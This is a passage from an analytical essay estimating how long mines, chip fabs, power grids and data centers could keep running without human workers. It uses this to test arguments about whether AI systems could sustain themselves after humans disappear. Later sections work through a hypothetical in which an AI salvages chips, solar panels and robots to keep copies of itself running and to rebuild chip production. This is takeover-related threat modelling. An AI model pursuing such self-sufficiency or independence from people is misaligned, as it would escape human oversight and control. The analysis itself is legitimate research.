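Some methods of mining avoid blasting, loading and hauling. More than half of the world's uranium comes from wells, which pump a weak acid or alkali through the ore underground and bring the dissolved metal up in the liquid. Copper companies have begun to try this method on suitable deposits. A well field might keep producing for weeks after its staff had gone, but only until the pumps broke down or the chemicals ran out. Quartz can't be mined this way because almost no acid dissolves it.

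Repair is harder to automate. Workers free trucks from mud, clear jammed crushers, change burst hoses, weld cracked buckets and reline furnaces, and most of these jobs differ each time. No purpose-built machine can do them all, so automating them may require general-purpose robots. Until then, a mine with no drivers, diggers or blasters would still need mechanics, and so would the smelter that processes its ore.

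## How far chip fabrication runs without people

Chip plants, or fabs, are closer to running without operators than any mine. The Gudai-Darri mine still needs people to dig ore, but in a modern fab nobody has to carry a wafer or load it into a machine. Yet TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, about 6,700 more than a year earlier.

### How wafers move

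Wafers travel in sealed plastic pods that hold up to 25 each. Small vehicles running on ceiling rails lower each pod onto a processing machine, called a tool. Inside the tool, a robot arm puts each wafer into a chamber, and the tool follows a recipe, which is a list of settings such as temperature, pressure and gas flow. When the tool has finished, a vehicle collects the pod, and software determines where it goes next.

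Making one layer of a chip takes separate tools to coat the wafer with photoresist, print the pattern and etch it. Other tools add metal or insulation, polish the wafer flat and measure the result. An advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps over about three months.

Fabs keep people away from the wafers partly because people shed skin and fibers, and a single speck can ruin a circuit. Scheduling is also too complicated to do by hand, because thousands of pods of wafers share the same tools and some wafers must reach the next step within hours, before their surfaces degrade. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes AI in the company's scheduling software, transport lines that connect separate fab areas, and a new carrier that extends automatic transport to packaging.

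### What the employees do

Technicians made up 28% of TSMC's employees at the end of 2025, and the group it calls professionals, many of them engineers, made up 49%. The rest were managers, assistant engineers and clerical staff. The number of professionals grew by 10% that year, while the number of technicians grew by 2%. TSMC may have been automating routine work faster than engineering, but its expansion of research and overseas plants could also explain the difference.

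Much of the work people still do is maintenance. The gases that etch a wafer also eat away the parts around it, and the chemicals that coat a wafer coat the chamber walls too. Eventually flakes fall onto the wafers. To prevent this, a technician stops the tool, opens the chamber, replaces the worn parts, cleans the walls and checks the seals for leaks. The tool then processes test wafers until its results are back within limits.

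Engineers handle the problems that maintenance doesn't prevent. If chips start failing, engineers have to find which of the 1,000 steps caused the fault, and perhaps adjust a recipe. TSMC made 12,682 different products with 305 manufacturing technologies in 2025, so it has many recipes to maintain.

More people work below and outside the cleanroom. The floor underneath, called the subfab, holds vacuum pumps, chillers and equipment that destroys toxic exhaust gas. Other systems purify water and filter air. Drivers deliver chemicals, and technicians connect the hoses and change the gas cylinders.

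TSMC does not need all of its employees to keep a fab running. Researchers could leave without stopping this year's production, and some jobs exist only because other people work at the plant. For instance, TSMC uses more than 1,800 outside security staff, and a plant without workers would need few of them.

An invented example gives a rough idea of how long a fab could run if everybody left. Suppose it has 100 kinds of tool, three of each, and a tool runs for 200 hours on average before it needs a person. If these stops happen at random, there is a 50% chance that all three tools of at least one kind will be down within 42 hours, and then no wafer can get through the whole process. If tools average 1,000 hours, the time rises to about nine days. A large fab has more than three of most tools and might last longer, but it would have to run for three months to finish even one wafer started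 after the people left.

### A night shift at Samsung

Samsung's chip output fell when many employees skipped an overnight shift after a rally over pay in April 2026. Their union put the fall at 58% for foundry chips, which Samsung makes to other companies' designs, and 18% for memory chips, according to Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026).

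The union had a reason to report a large drop, but even by its figure, memory production was still 82% of normal. Memory lines make huge quantities of a few products, which may be why they needed less attention that night. In July 2024, when about 6,500 people went on strike, Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung's chip lines were running smoothly around the clock, but the strikers were fewer than a tenth of the chip division's employees.

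Samsung took the threat of a longer strike more seriously. Before an 18-day walkout planned for May 2026, it started fewer wafers on its lines, because stopping partway through production can ruin wafers worth $20,000 each. Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung thought a full shutdown was possible. The company also lined up essential workers under a court injunction, according to Financial News (2026). One analyst, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that after an 18-day stop the lines would need another two to three weeks to stabilize, even with the staff back.

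TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026) reported that analysts expected little effect on quarterly revenue. Revenue could hold up even with a serious loss of output, since a company can sell from stock and charge more when chips are scarce. None of these cases shows how a fab would run with nobody in it, but the April shift suggests that software can keep wafers moving for a night with far fewer people than usual.

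### Autonomous fabs by 2030

Manufacturers plan to need even fewer people. Samsung (2026) says all its manufacturing will take place in "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. The Korea Times (2026) reported that its rival SK hynix also wants an autonomous fab by 2030.

Neither announcement promises a plant without maintenance staff. "Lights-out" production means nobody needs to be on the factory floor while the machines are working. A fab can run that way for a night or a week and still need hundreds of people to repair it. AI that predicts pump failures makes repairs easier to schedule, but a person still has to replace the pump.

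Samsung has separately set up a robotics team for the manual work, and its first target is likely to be preventive maintenance, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*. Samsung plans to choose partner companies this year, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into fabs from 2028, according to 이 (2026), in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*. People still maintain the tools, supply parts and look after the buildings' systems.

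The robots already at work in fabs mostly inspect equipment. Since April 2026, two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots have made over 90,000 inspections in the subfab of GlobalFoundries' Singapore plant, completing 99% of their missions. GlobalFoundries will start testing Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas, early in 2027, partly to find out which tasks it can do, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reported in November that the three chipmakers were still working out common standards for charging fab robots. This work is useful preparation, but robots are still a long way from being able to rebuild an etching chamber.

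As of late 2026, no advanced fab is known to run without maintenance staff. If the 2028 and 2030 dates hold, the plants will need fewer people, but nobody has announced when they will need no people at all.

### One machine and its suppliers

Even a fab that could maintain itself would need new tools and spare parts. The most complicated tool is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes it. One machine at an Intel plant, pictured in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), weighs 165 tons.

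The machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, 50,000 times a second. Each droplet becomes a hot plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machine guides it with mirrors in a vacuum. Some of the tin settles on the mirror nearest the plasma, so engineers periodically have to replace that mirror.

The German company Trumpf builds the laser. Zeiss, also German, is the only company that supplies mirrors for these machines, and it polishes them to within a fraction of a nanometer. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds light sources in San Diego, and the Dutch company VDL makes precision parts such as the modules that handle wafers. These companies have suppliers too. The laser needs mirrors, power electronics and pumps, while Zeiss needs special glass, coating equipment and instruments that can measure a bump smaller than an atom.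 Those instruments contain chips, so making the machines that a fab uses requires chips from a fab.

ASML's *2025 Annual Report* reports 5,100 suppliers. Many must sell ordinary goods and services such as office furniture or catering. But if only a tenth make something an ASML machine requires, that is still about 500 companies, and most of them presumably have people on the factory floor.

ASML had more than 44,000 employees in 2025 and sold 535 systems of all kinds, or about one for every 82 employees. Workers assemble the machines largely by hand, in cleanrooms. Around 10,000 employees work in customer support, installing, repairing and upgrading machines at customers' plants. They use AI to diagnose faults, according to ASML, but still do the repairs themselves. Evertiq (2026) reported that when ASML announced a net cut of about 1,700 jobs in early 2026, it said manufacturing and customer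 support would continue to grow.

A fab could keep running after ASML closed, because its lithography machines can last for decades with good care. ASML already reuses 90% of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories, but reuse requires repair workshops, and some parts can't be repaired forever. A machine industry could therefore reach adequacy, making some chips without people, with the lithography machines it inherited. To become self-sufficient, it would also have to replace Zeiss, Trumpf and the other essential suppliers, or invent a way to do without them.

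The same applies to the companies that make etching, coating and measuring tools, and to those that supply materials. TSMC lists 25 major suppliers of wafers, chemicals, lithography materials, gases and polishing supplies. It usually has several in each category, so it could keep operating if it lost one, but not if it lost every supplier of a gas. It also sends experts to suppliers' factories to train managers and frontline workers in quality control, so those suppliers evidently still depend on skilled people and on TSMC's help to train them.

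### Packaging and testing

To turn a finished wafer into working AI chips, another plant has to cut it up, test the pieces and join the good ones to memory chips. TSMC does much of this work, using high-bandwidth memory from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. The memory is itself a stack of chips, so it goes through its own packaging before it reaches TSMC.

Packaging has been harder to automate than wafer processing because the products vary more in shape. A standard pod fits any standard wafer, but a packaging line also handles panels, frames, trays and stacks of chips. TSMC's new carrier is supposed to let one transport system move several of these. In testing, thousands of needles press against each chip's contacts. The needles wear out and pick up dirt, so technicians clean and replace them. Other factories then mount the packaged chips on circuit boards and build them into servers with power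 supplies, cooling and many cables.

This part of the chain also takes a long time to set up. SK hynix's packaging plant in Indiana should have a working cleanroom in the second half of 2028 and begin volume production in the third quarter of 2029, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). Even a company that already knows how to make the product is therefore allowing perhaps a year to bring the plant into full operation.

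### Could machines relearn the trade?

Robots physically able to do all this work would also need to know how to do it. In his debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge gained through practice, such as which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning, and nobody has written it all down.

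Cotra has two replies. Companies could train AI on this work before the people were gone, since automating it would be profitable. Or AI could become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

TSMC began building a chip plant in Arizona in 2021. In 2023 it postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. It had also sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for training. In the end the plant began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, and a TSMC executive reportedly said that its yield, the share of chips that work, was slightly better than at similar plants in Taiwan.

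So the know-how could move from Taiwan to Arizona in a few years, with results as good as the original plant's. That is some support for Cotra's view, but about half of the roughly 2,200 employees in Phoenix in 2024 had come from Taiwan. The plant shows how quickly people can learn from experts. Lee's thought experiment removes all the experts, so we can't infer from Arizona how long learning would take in that case.

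The American nuclear weapons program is a closer comparison. It stopped making a classified material known as Fogbank around 1989, then needed more of it about a decade later. By then it had few records of the process, and nearly everyone who had made the material was gone. The program built a new plant, but the material it produced was not right. Investigators eventually found that the old process had left in an important impurity, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers had not known this, so the program could not have learned it even by interviewing all of them.

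Recovering Fogbank, a single material, took most of a decade. An advanced fab uses hundreds of materials, which makes Lee's estimate of "decades" seem less exaggerated. But the investigators solved the problem by experiment, as Cotra expects AI to do, and they had no AI to help them.

Under a policy called "Copy Exactly!", Intel built new fabs to match the original as closely as possible, down to the length of pipes, because its engineers could not be sure which differences would affect the chips. An AI that inherited a working fab would also not need to know which details mattered, until a supplier disappeared and it had to use a different gas or pump.

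Much of what chip workers know is written down. TSMC's employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and the company is turning years of manufacturing experience into standard software processes. Samsung has built a platform that shares live production data with its equipment and parts suppliers, as a step toward unmanned fabs, according to TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026). AI could learn a great deal from such records, and also from video, since TSMC's staff already use wearable devices to work with colleagues elsewhere.

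But the records belong to many companies. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of chip workplaces in which 33% of the chemical products contained at least one secret ingredient. A fab's own files would not explain how to make those products. The AI would also need the suppliers' files, and probably those of the suppliers' suppliers.

Experiments also take time, however fast the AI thinks. If a wafer takes three months to pass through a fab, an AI that waited for each batch before changing the process would get only 40 attempts in ten years. Engineers avoid most of this delay by testing a few steps at a time and running many variations in parallel, and an AI could do the same. But some faults appear only in finished chips, so finding them would still be slow.

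Lee also doubts that companies have much reason to automate the last jobs, since replacing people would save some salaries but might not make the machines run any faster. Cotra answers that the larger gain would come from building more fabs, and Clara Collier adds that American plants can't find enough trained people. The plans from 2026 support Cotra and Collier. Doh Seung-yong, who leads SK hynix's digital work, said that the company wants an autonomous fab because new plants take so long to build and it needs more output from the ones it has. Samsung also wants to avoid strikes.

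Lee's estimate looks too long if companies spend the next several years training AI and robots on fab work, as they now intend to. It looks more reasonable if people disappeared in 2026, before that training. Lee said he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. His scenario also makes the task easier for the machines, because the rest of humanity is still there to supply electricity, chemicals and spare parts. In Cotra's test, the machines would have to relearn all those trades at once, while their existing chips wore out.

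### Going back to older chips

Machines might not need the most advanced fabs. Chips from around 2020 did not require EUV lithography. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, with older machines that shine ultraviolet light through a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Chips from around 2006 did not need the water film either.

Older chips would need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, and that efficiency has doubled roughly every 2.7 years. The table extends that trend back to 2006, further than Epoch AI's data support. The assumed power use of today's AI data centers is 30 gigawatts, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of "tens of gigawatts".

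| Chips from about | How the finest patterns are printed | Electricity for the same computation | Power to match today's data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | EUV light | 1× | 30 gigawatts |
| 2020 | Ultraviolet light through water | 3× | 90 gigawatts |
| 2006 | Ultraviolet light through air | 100× | 3,000 gigawatts |

Epoch AI also gives an efficiency gain of about 40% a year, faster than doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate the last factor would be about 400 instead of 100. But some of the improvement came from better designs and less precise numbers, and many of those methods could also work on chips from an old fab. Going back may therefore lose less efficiency than the table suggests.

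Giving up EUV looks surprisingly feasible. It would remove the need for the tin droplets, Trumpf's laser and Zeiss's most difficult mirrors, but would require about three times the electricity. It would also require six or seven times as many chips, because performance per chip has grown by about 1.6 times a year. Huawei already makes AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain without access to EUV machines, and accounted for about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025.

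Older lithography machines also come mainly from ASML, with lenses from Zeiss, and the chips they make still need pure wafers, photoresist, gases and packaging. Going back to the chips of 2006 would simplify the supply chain further, but matching today's computing power with them would take 3,000 gigawatts, nearly as much electricity as the whole world uses. With today's 30 gigawatts, they would provide about 1% of today's computing power. Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025, so 1% is equivalent to about 200,000 of them. That might be enough for an AI population that only had to maintain itself, although large models would run slowly when spread over so many weak chips.

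Older fabs do not necessarily depend less on people. Many plants that use smaller wafers have no ceiling transport, because an operator can easily carry a box of 6- or 8-inch wafers. A plant that made old designs on modern, automated lines would probably need the fewest people, but it would still need modern transport robots and spare parts.

The American hobbyist Sam Zeloof, working alone in his parents' garage, made chips of roughly 1970s complexity, though he bought his wafers and chemicals, and much of his equipment was secondhand. Such chips could control a pump or a simple machine tool, but they could not run a modern AI model.

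Robots would be hard to run on old chips. If a robot's computer uses 100 watts today, a computer of equal performance built with 2006 chips would use about 10 kilowatts and drain a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in 12 minutes. The robots could instead take instructions by radio from computers in a building, but then every repair in a mine, a subfab or a substation would depend on a working network.

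## How long power and data centers run without people

If everyone vanished, machine industry would run short of electricity long before it ran short of chips or ore. Mine pumps and chip fab tools stop when they lose power, and a robot controlled from a data center stops when the data center does. How soon this happened would depend on how long the grid could be controlled and repaired. AI could plausibly take over control, which consists mostly of reading screens and sending commands, but repairs require physical work.

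### Operators, fuel and line crews

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations have to generate electricity as fast as customers use it. When they fall behind, their generators slow down. If the generators slow too much, safety systems disconnect them, and the remaining stations have more to supply. Automatic controls correct small imbalances within seconds. Operators handle the large ones and also decide which stations should start up and which lines a repair crew can safely switch off.

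In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas raised demand for heating and froze power stations and their fuel supplies. The stations could not meet demand, so operators had to disconnect customers until demand matched supply, as Crump explains in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (2022). The grid company later said the grid had come within about four and a half minutes of complete collapse.

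Too little demand is also a problem. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that demand in Ontario fell by 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts, or about 10%, during the 2020 lockdowns, and that operators had to cut generation to match. If everybody vanished, demand would follow a pattern unlike any in the data used by forecasting software.

Power station operators adjust output, coordinate voltage and frequency with the grid's control room, and make small repairs such as tightening leaking pipe joints, according to O*NET OnLine's *Power Plant Operators*. Other people supply the fuel. Gas wells and pipeline compressors need crews, and at most coal stations bulldozers push coal from an outdoor heap onto a conveyor. Nuclear plants need fuel less often. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission says operators replace about a third of a reactor's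 fuel every year or two. American reactors run for an average of 584 days between planned stops, and refueling takes about 30 days, according to NukeWorker's *nuclear industry statistics*.

The number of people on site at power plants varies widely. Combined Cycle Journal's *WattBridge* describes gas-fired stations near Houston that run only when demand is high. Each eight-turbine site has a supervisor, an operator, a mechanic and an electrical technician. Roving crews do the larger repairs, and the turbines are monitored day and night from a remote center. The construction company Primoris generally assigns four technicians to a 250-megawatt solar farm, according to Energy Jobline (2025). For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Measuring Employment Generated by the Nuclear Power Sector* puts the staff at about 600, including permanent contractors.

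| Plant | Regular staff | Per 100 MW of capacity | Per 100 MW of average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, for peak demand, 384 MW | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Solar, 250 MW | 4 | 1.6 | 6 |
| Nuclear, 1,000 MW | 600 | 60 | 66 |

The last column assumes that the solar farm averages 25% of its full output and the reactor 91%. The Houston turbines averaged only about 10% in 2022. The reactor needs almost 40 times as many people as the solar farm per unit of capacity, but about ten times as many per unit of electricity produced.

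The nuclear figure may be too high for plants with several reactors, which can share staff. The U.S. Energy Information Administration counts 94 reactors at 54 American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Jobs* gives a range of 500 to 800 workers per plant, which works out to roughly 290 to 460 per reactor. Many of those workers are security guards, whom a plant would hardly need if there were no people.

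These numbers exclude the people who repair the lines between power stations and their customers. A region needs few of them in calm weather, but after Hurricane Helene, utilities brought in about 50,000 workers from across the United States and Canada to restore power to the places that had lost it, including Spruce Pine.

### Sites with nobody there

Many solar farms, wind farms and hydroelectric plants have no permanent staff. Neither do most substations, where transformers change the voltage between long-distance and local lines. Cypress Creek Renewables' *Independent Solar Farm Development and Operation Overview Exhibit Q* (2019) calls a solar farm an "unmanned facility" to reassure neighbors that nobody stays near the equipment long enough for its magnetic fields to matter.

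Technicians still visit solar plants, however. Solar Industry's *Help For Getting A Handle On Large-Scale Solar O&M Relationships* explains that an operator either keeps staff on site or monitors the plant remotely and sends a crew when something breaks. The work requires skill, and under Consumers Energy's *Exhibit D OM Management Plan* (2026), the Michigan utility's solar and battery technicians train for 18 months.

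A typical large solar farm needs crews to maintain and repair it. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Capital Cost and Performance Characteristic Estimates* (2020) describes a 150-megawatt design with 487,500 panels, which motors tilt to follow the sun. About 60 inverters convert the panels' direct current into the alternating current that the grid uses. The budget covers planned maintenance, unexpected repairs, a reserve for the inverters and two cleanings a year. Rain cleans the panels in wet places, but in dry, dusty ones crews may have to wash them every couple of months with water they truck in.

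Bare soil blows away as dust, and some of it would settle on solar panels. This is a problem for the asymmetry claim that panels work as well over dead farmland as anywhere else.

Wind turbines need more attention because they have more moving parts. A 2016 study of about 350 offshore turbines found that each had around eight failures a year, most minor. Onshore turbines are easier to reach, but someone still has to climb them to make repairs.

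### Robots for power lines and servers

Most of the robots that work on power lines inspect them. Drones photograph the insulators, and the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec has developed machines that crawl along live cables to check for damage. Others do physical work, such as the robot arms on bucket trucks that Chinese utilities use to strip and connect live wires while a crew positions the truck and supervises. Since 2024, the Japanese railway company JR West has used a large two-armed robot on a crane to maintain the wires above its tracks, but a person in a cab controls every movement. None of these machines could drive to a fallen line after a storm, clear the tree, replace the pole and restring the wire without help.

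A data center should be easier for robots to maintain because it has flat floors, good lighting and thousands of identical parts. Robots have fetched tapes in computer storage libraries for decades, and Alibaba has a robot that swaps failed disks. Microsoft researchers have built prototypes that clean and reconnect the plugs of fiber-optic cables, a delicate job in a crowded rack. Beyond these narrow tasks, human technicians still replace power supplies, memory and whole servers, and mechanics look after the pumps, chillers and backup generators.

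Data center companies can also avoid repairs by leaving a failed server in place and moving its work to another. In 2018 Microsoft did without repairs entirely, sealing 855 servers in a nitrogen-filled steel capsule and sinking it off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. Six failed in about two years with nobody touching them, compared with eight of the 135 servers in a similar group on land. Microsoft suspected that it helped to have no oxygen in the capsule and no people bumping into the equipment.

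This is the best evidence that computers can run for a long time without technicians. The servers were ordinary, rather than the hot, densely packed kind that runs large AI models, and the sea cooled them. More importantly, their electricity came through a cable from Orkney, where people were still looking after the grid.

### The first days without operators

Utilities have never left a large grid to run by itself, so every estimate of how long one would last is an educated guess. The most detailed is *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una's answer to a reader's question. Una drew on months spent in power station control rooms and on conversations with nuclear operators and pipeline experts.

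| Type of plant | Una's estimate of unattended running | Likely reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours for many plants | Unanswered alarms, or no coal in the bunkers |
| Gas, with a steam turbine | A day or two | Unanswered alarms or low pipeline pressure |
| Gas, without a steam turbine | About three days | Low pipeline pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A safety rule that requires an operator to respond |
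| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

Una expected the grid to fail before most of its power stations did. Scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours, and within a day nearly all of the United States and Canada would be dark, apart from a few places near dams.

The answer is undated, but it assumes that coal supplies 51% of American electricity, as it did in the early 2000s. Coal now supplies about a sixth. Losing every coal station overnight would do less damage than Una supposed, and automatic switches might save much of the grid by cutting off some customers. But gas has largely replaced coal, and Una's experts thought that pipelines in most regions would keep their pressure for only one to three days without people. A reasonable guess for a large grid today is half a day to several days, with pockets near dams lasting for weeks.

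The actual time could be much shorter, because a grid with no one to restart it stops for good at its first big failure, even if every machine in it still works. On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds of a rapid rise in voltage, with all their operators at work. The operators restored most of the power by the next morning by starting hydroelectric dams that could run without outside electricity, drawing power from France and Morocco, and reconnecting one area at a time.

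Research does little to narrow the range. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) calls the literature on the human side of grid resilience "very poor", because nearly all of it concerns bad weather and cyberattacks. Wormuth and colleagues conclude that more research is needed on how many staff a utility can safely lose, and add that a utility that lost too many would have to spend enormous sums to regain the knowledge those workers had.

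If people disappeared gradually, the grid would decline more slowly. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how this might happen in a severe pandemic. For several weeks, understaffed utilities repair storm damage too slowly, and small blackouts become common. Eventually supply and demand differ enough to shut down the power stations, and too few workers are left to restart them. Telephones, water and fuel production fail next, followed by deliveries of the spare parts needed to repair the grid. Some of these failures take less than a day and others take months.

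### With AI at the controls

These estimates assume that nobody responds to the alarms. An AI with access to the control rooms could respond to them, so the machines might run considerably longer than estimated.

Una also considers a slower catastrophe in which operators have time to prepare. They could split the grid into small islands so that a failure in one wouldn't spread, cut off customers who no longer mattered, and ignore alarms that only protected the environment. Nuclear plants might then run for a year or more, and dams might run until an essential part wore out. AI could make the same decisions, and it would have far fewer customers to supply once homes and shops were empty.

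Una's estimate for coal, however, doesn't apply without workers. Coal stations keep enough coal for 45 to 60 days, which could last six months at reduced output, but bulldozer drivers have to move it to the bunkers. Without them, a station can burn only the coal already in its bunkers, usually enough for 8 to 24 hours. Gas stations would still depend on wells and pipelines. Even with fuel, their turbines have to stop for maintenance. The record for continuous running by one large modern type on American-style grids is 206 days, according to Power Magazine's *Optimizing Combined Cycle Power Plant Operations*.

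Reactors would run longest among the plants that need fuel. At a random moment, the average American reactor is halfway through its 584-day run and has about 290 days left. Some would stop much earlier because of a leak or a failed pump. Software alone might therefore keep parts of a grid working for months and dams running for perhaps a few years. The supplied area would shrink after every storm that brought down a line.

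A data center that lost its grid connection would stop much sooner. Its batteries typically last 5 to 15 minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start, and the generators usually have fuel for one to three days. Some AI data centers have their own gas turbines, which can run without the grid but still need gas from a pipeline. Cooling can fail even while the power is on. If the pumps stop, a tightly packed rack of AI chips overheats within minutes and has to shut down.

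### An isolated solar site

A data center with its own solar panels and batteries needs no fuel or distant power lines. But most solar inverters match the grid's voltage and frequency and switch off when the grid fails, partly to protect line workers. An isolated site needs grid-forming inverters, which set the voltage and frequency themselves. These are on sale, and many island grids and remote mines already use them.

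Suppose such a site is left untouched with the 60 inverters of the 150-megawatt design, and each inverter runs for two years on average before it needs a person. If they fail at random, about half will be down after 17 months and three-quarters after less than three years. Power would decline gradually, and the AI could switch off servers to match. But a fault in a shared component, such as the main transformer or the control system, could shut down the whole site in the first week.

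Power and data centers would therefore probably run for between a few weeks and a few years without people, and small separate systems would last longest. Automated lighthouses run on solar panels and batteries with perhaps one or two maintenance visits a year, although a lighthouse needs only a tiny fraction of the power of an AI server.

### How long the hardware lasts

AI Impacts' figure of five to seven years for a GPU is close to the five or six years over which large cloud companies currently spread the cost of their servers. But accountants choose that period by estimating when newer chips will make the old ones uneconomic, and an uneconomic chip can still work. In late 2025 Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still in full use.

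When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs in 2024, the training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta blamed about half of the interruptions on faulty GPUs or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault each year. Some faults presumably disappeared after a restart, so fewer than 9% of the chips would fail permanently.

If 9% of chips did fail every year, 62% would still work after five years, 52% after seven and 15% after twenty. AI Impacts' figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a typical heavily used chip lasts, but many would last far longer.

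Temperature has a large effect on how long chips last. Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, ran from 2012 to 2019, and its engineers had to rework the GPUs three times. A 2020 study of Titan found that the GPUs' reliability depended closely on how well the cooling system removed their heat. An AI that could not buy replacements could run its chips slowly and keep them cool, which a company in a hurry would be unlikely to do.

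The other equipment in a solar-powered data center wears out at very different rates. These are typical engineering figures, and most assume regular maintenance.

| Equipment | Failure or aging | Typical service life |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Up to 9% fail a year under heavy use | 5–7 years, often longer |
| Hard disks | 1–2% fail a year, more as they age | 5–10 years |
| Lead-acid backup batteries | Lose capacity faster when warm | 3–6 years |
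| Lithium batteries | Lose about 2% of capacity a year | 10–15 years |
| Fans and pumps | Bearings and seals wear out | 5–15 years |
| Chillers | Leaks and worn compressors | 15–25 years |
| Solar inverters | Electronic parts and fans fail | 10–15 years |
| Solar panels | Lose about 0.5% of output a year | 30 years or more |

The panels are by far the most durable item. The site would need several sets of batteries, inverters and pumps in the lifetime of one set of panels. A small solar plant connected to the grid in Lugano, Switzerland, in 1982 was still working 35 years later, and more than half its panels still gave over 80% of their original power.

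### The salvage objection

Panels and chips can last so long that machines might not need a working supply chain on the day people disappeared. A comment under *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), a post about a sudden leap to superhuman AI, makes this objection to the argument from labor.

The commenter imagines that every human dies at the same moment. One AI, about as clever as John von Neumann, is running on a chip connected to a solar panel, and it controls two robots. The robots salvage more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and they build more robots from scrap. The panels will last for 30 years, and the chips will last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. The robots can repair one another. The AIs and robots might take a very long time to make their own chips, but the commenter thinks the AI "has all the time in the world".

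An AI that rebuilt the chip industry could also make it simpler than ours. The commenter suggests drawing circuits directly with electron beams instead of printing them with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Chipmakers already use electron beams to make the masks they print from, but the method is far too slow for mass production. An AI with no competitors could compensate by filling warehouses with these slow machines. The fab would then no longer need the tool that is hardest to build, but it would still depend on its other suppliers.

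Another commenter replied that the power grid would fail within days, and the AI with it. When told that the solar panel was there to avoid relying on the grid, this commenter agreed that such an AI could rebuild its supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

The objection identifies a gap in the five-step argument, which does not show that the industry that builds replacement machines must already exist on the first day without people. If existing hardware lasts 30 years, the machines have that long to learn how to build replacements.

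### Who keeps the first site running

An AI can run on a modest amount of power. A server with eight recent GPUs, enough to run a large model, draws about 10 kilowatts, or perhaps 12 with cooling. Supplying it around the clock in a sunny place would take about 120 solar panels and 180 kilowatt-hours of batteries, as much as three electric cars hold. The AI could pause during cloudy weather.

Two robots would be too few to keep each other running. If each works for 200 hours on average before it breaks down, and the other needs 10 hours to repair it, there is about a 5% chance during each repair that the second robot breaks too, leaving neither able to fix the other. After 14 repairs, or roughly nine weeks, both are more likely than not to have stopped. With ten such robots, the chance that all are broken at any one moment is less than one in a million. So the first site must already have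 a team of robots that can repair each other.

It also needs the right equipment in one place before the people go. A typical AI data center in late 2026 has the chips but depends on the grid. A typical solar farm has no AI servers, and its inverters would switch off when the grid failed. The telephone and internet networks would fail too as their backup batteries ran down, so an AI in one place could not direct robots in another for long. Someone could build a site that had everything, and it would not be very expensive, but none is publicly known. The objection therefore depends on people or AI preparing such a site in advance.

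### Whether the chips would run out

Suppose the first site survives and grows into a settlement using 10,000 AI chips. The chips and their cooling would draw about 15 megawatts, less than half the average output of the 150-megawatt solar farm. The U.S. Energy Information Administration has another version of that design with 200 megawatt-hours of batteries, which would power the chips and cooling for about 13 hours.

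If 9% of the chips fail every year, the settlement needs 900 replacements a year. The commenter expects large data centers to hold hundreds of millions of GPUs. That is far too many, since companies had shipped only about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, but the mistake hardly matters here.

The formula for stored grain also works for stored chips, with damp and corrosion in place of insects and mold. If 5% of the unused chips spoil each year, a single abandoned data center with 100,000 of them would supply the settlement for about 38 years. If 10% spoil each year, the supply would last 25 years. If working chips lasted only six years, in line with AI Impacts' estimate, the same store would last 28 years at 5% spoilage. With access to all 20 million chips, the settlement could continue for a century or more.

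The salvage objection is right on this point, at least for a small AI population. Salvage would help a large one much less. If AI systems ran all 20 million chips and could not make more, half would fail in seven or eight years at the same failure rate.

Batteries would be a tighter limit, because lithium cells age even when unused and few would be much use after 20 years. The settlement could do without batteries by running only in daylight or moving next to a dam. It could replace its inverters and pumps with ones from other sites for a long time.

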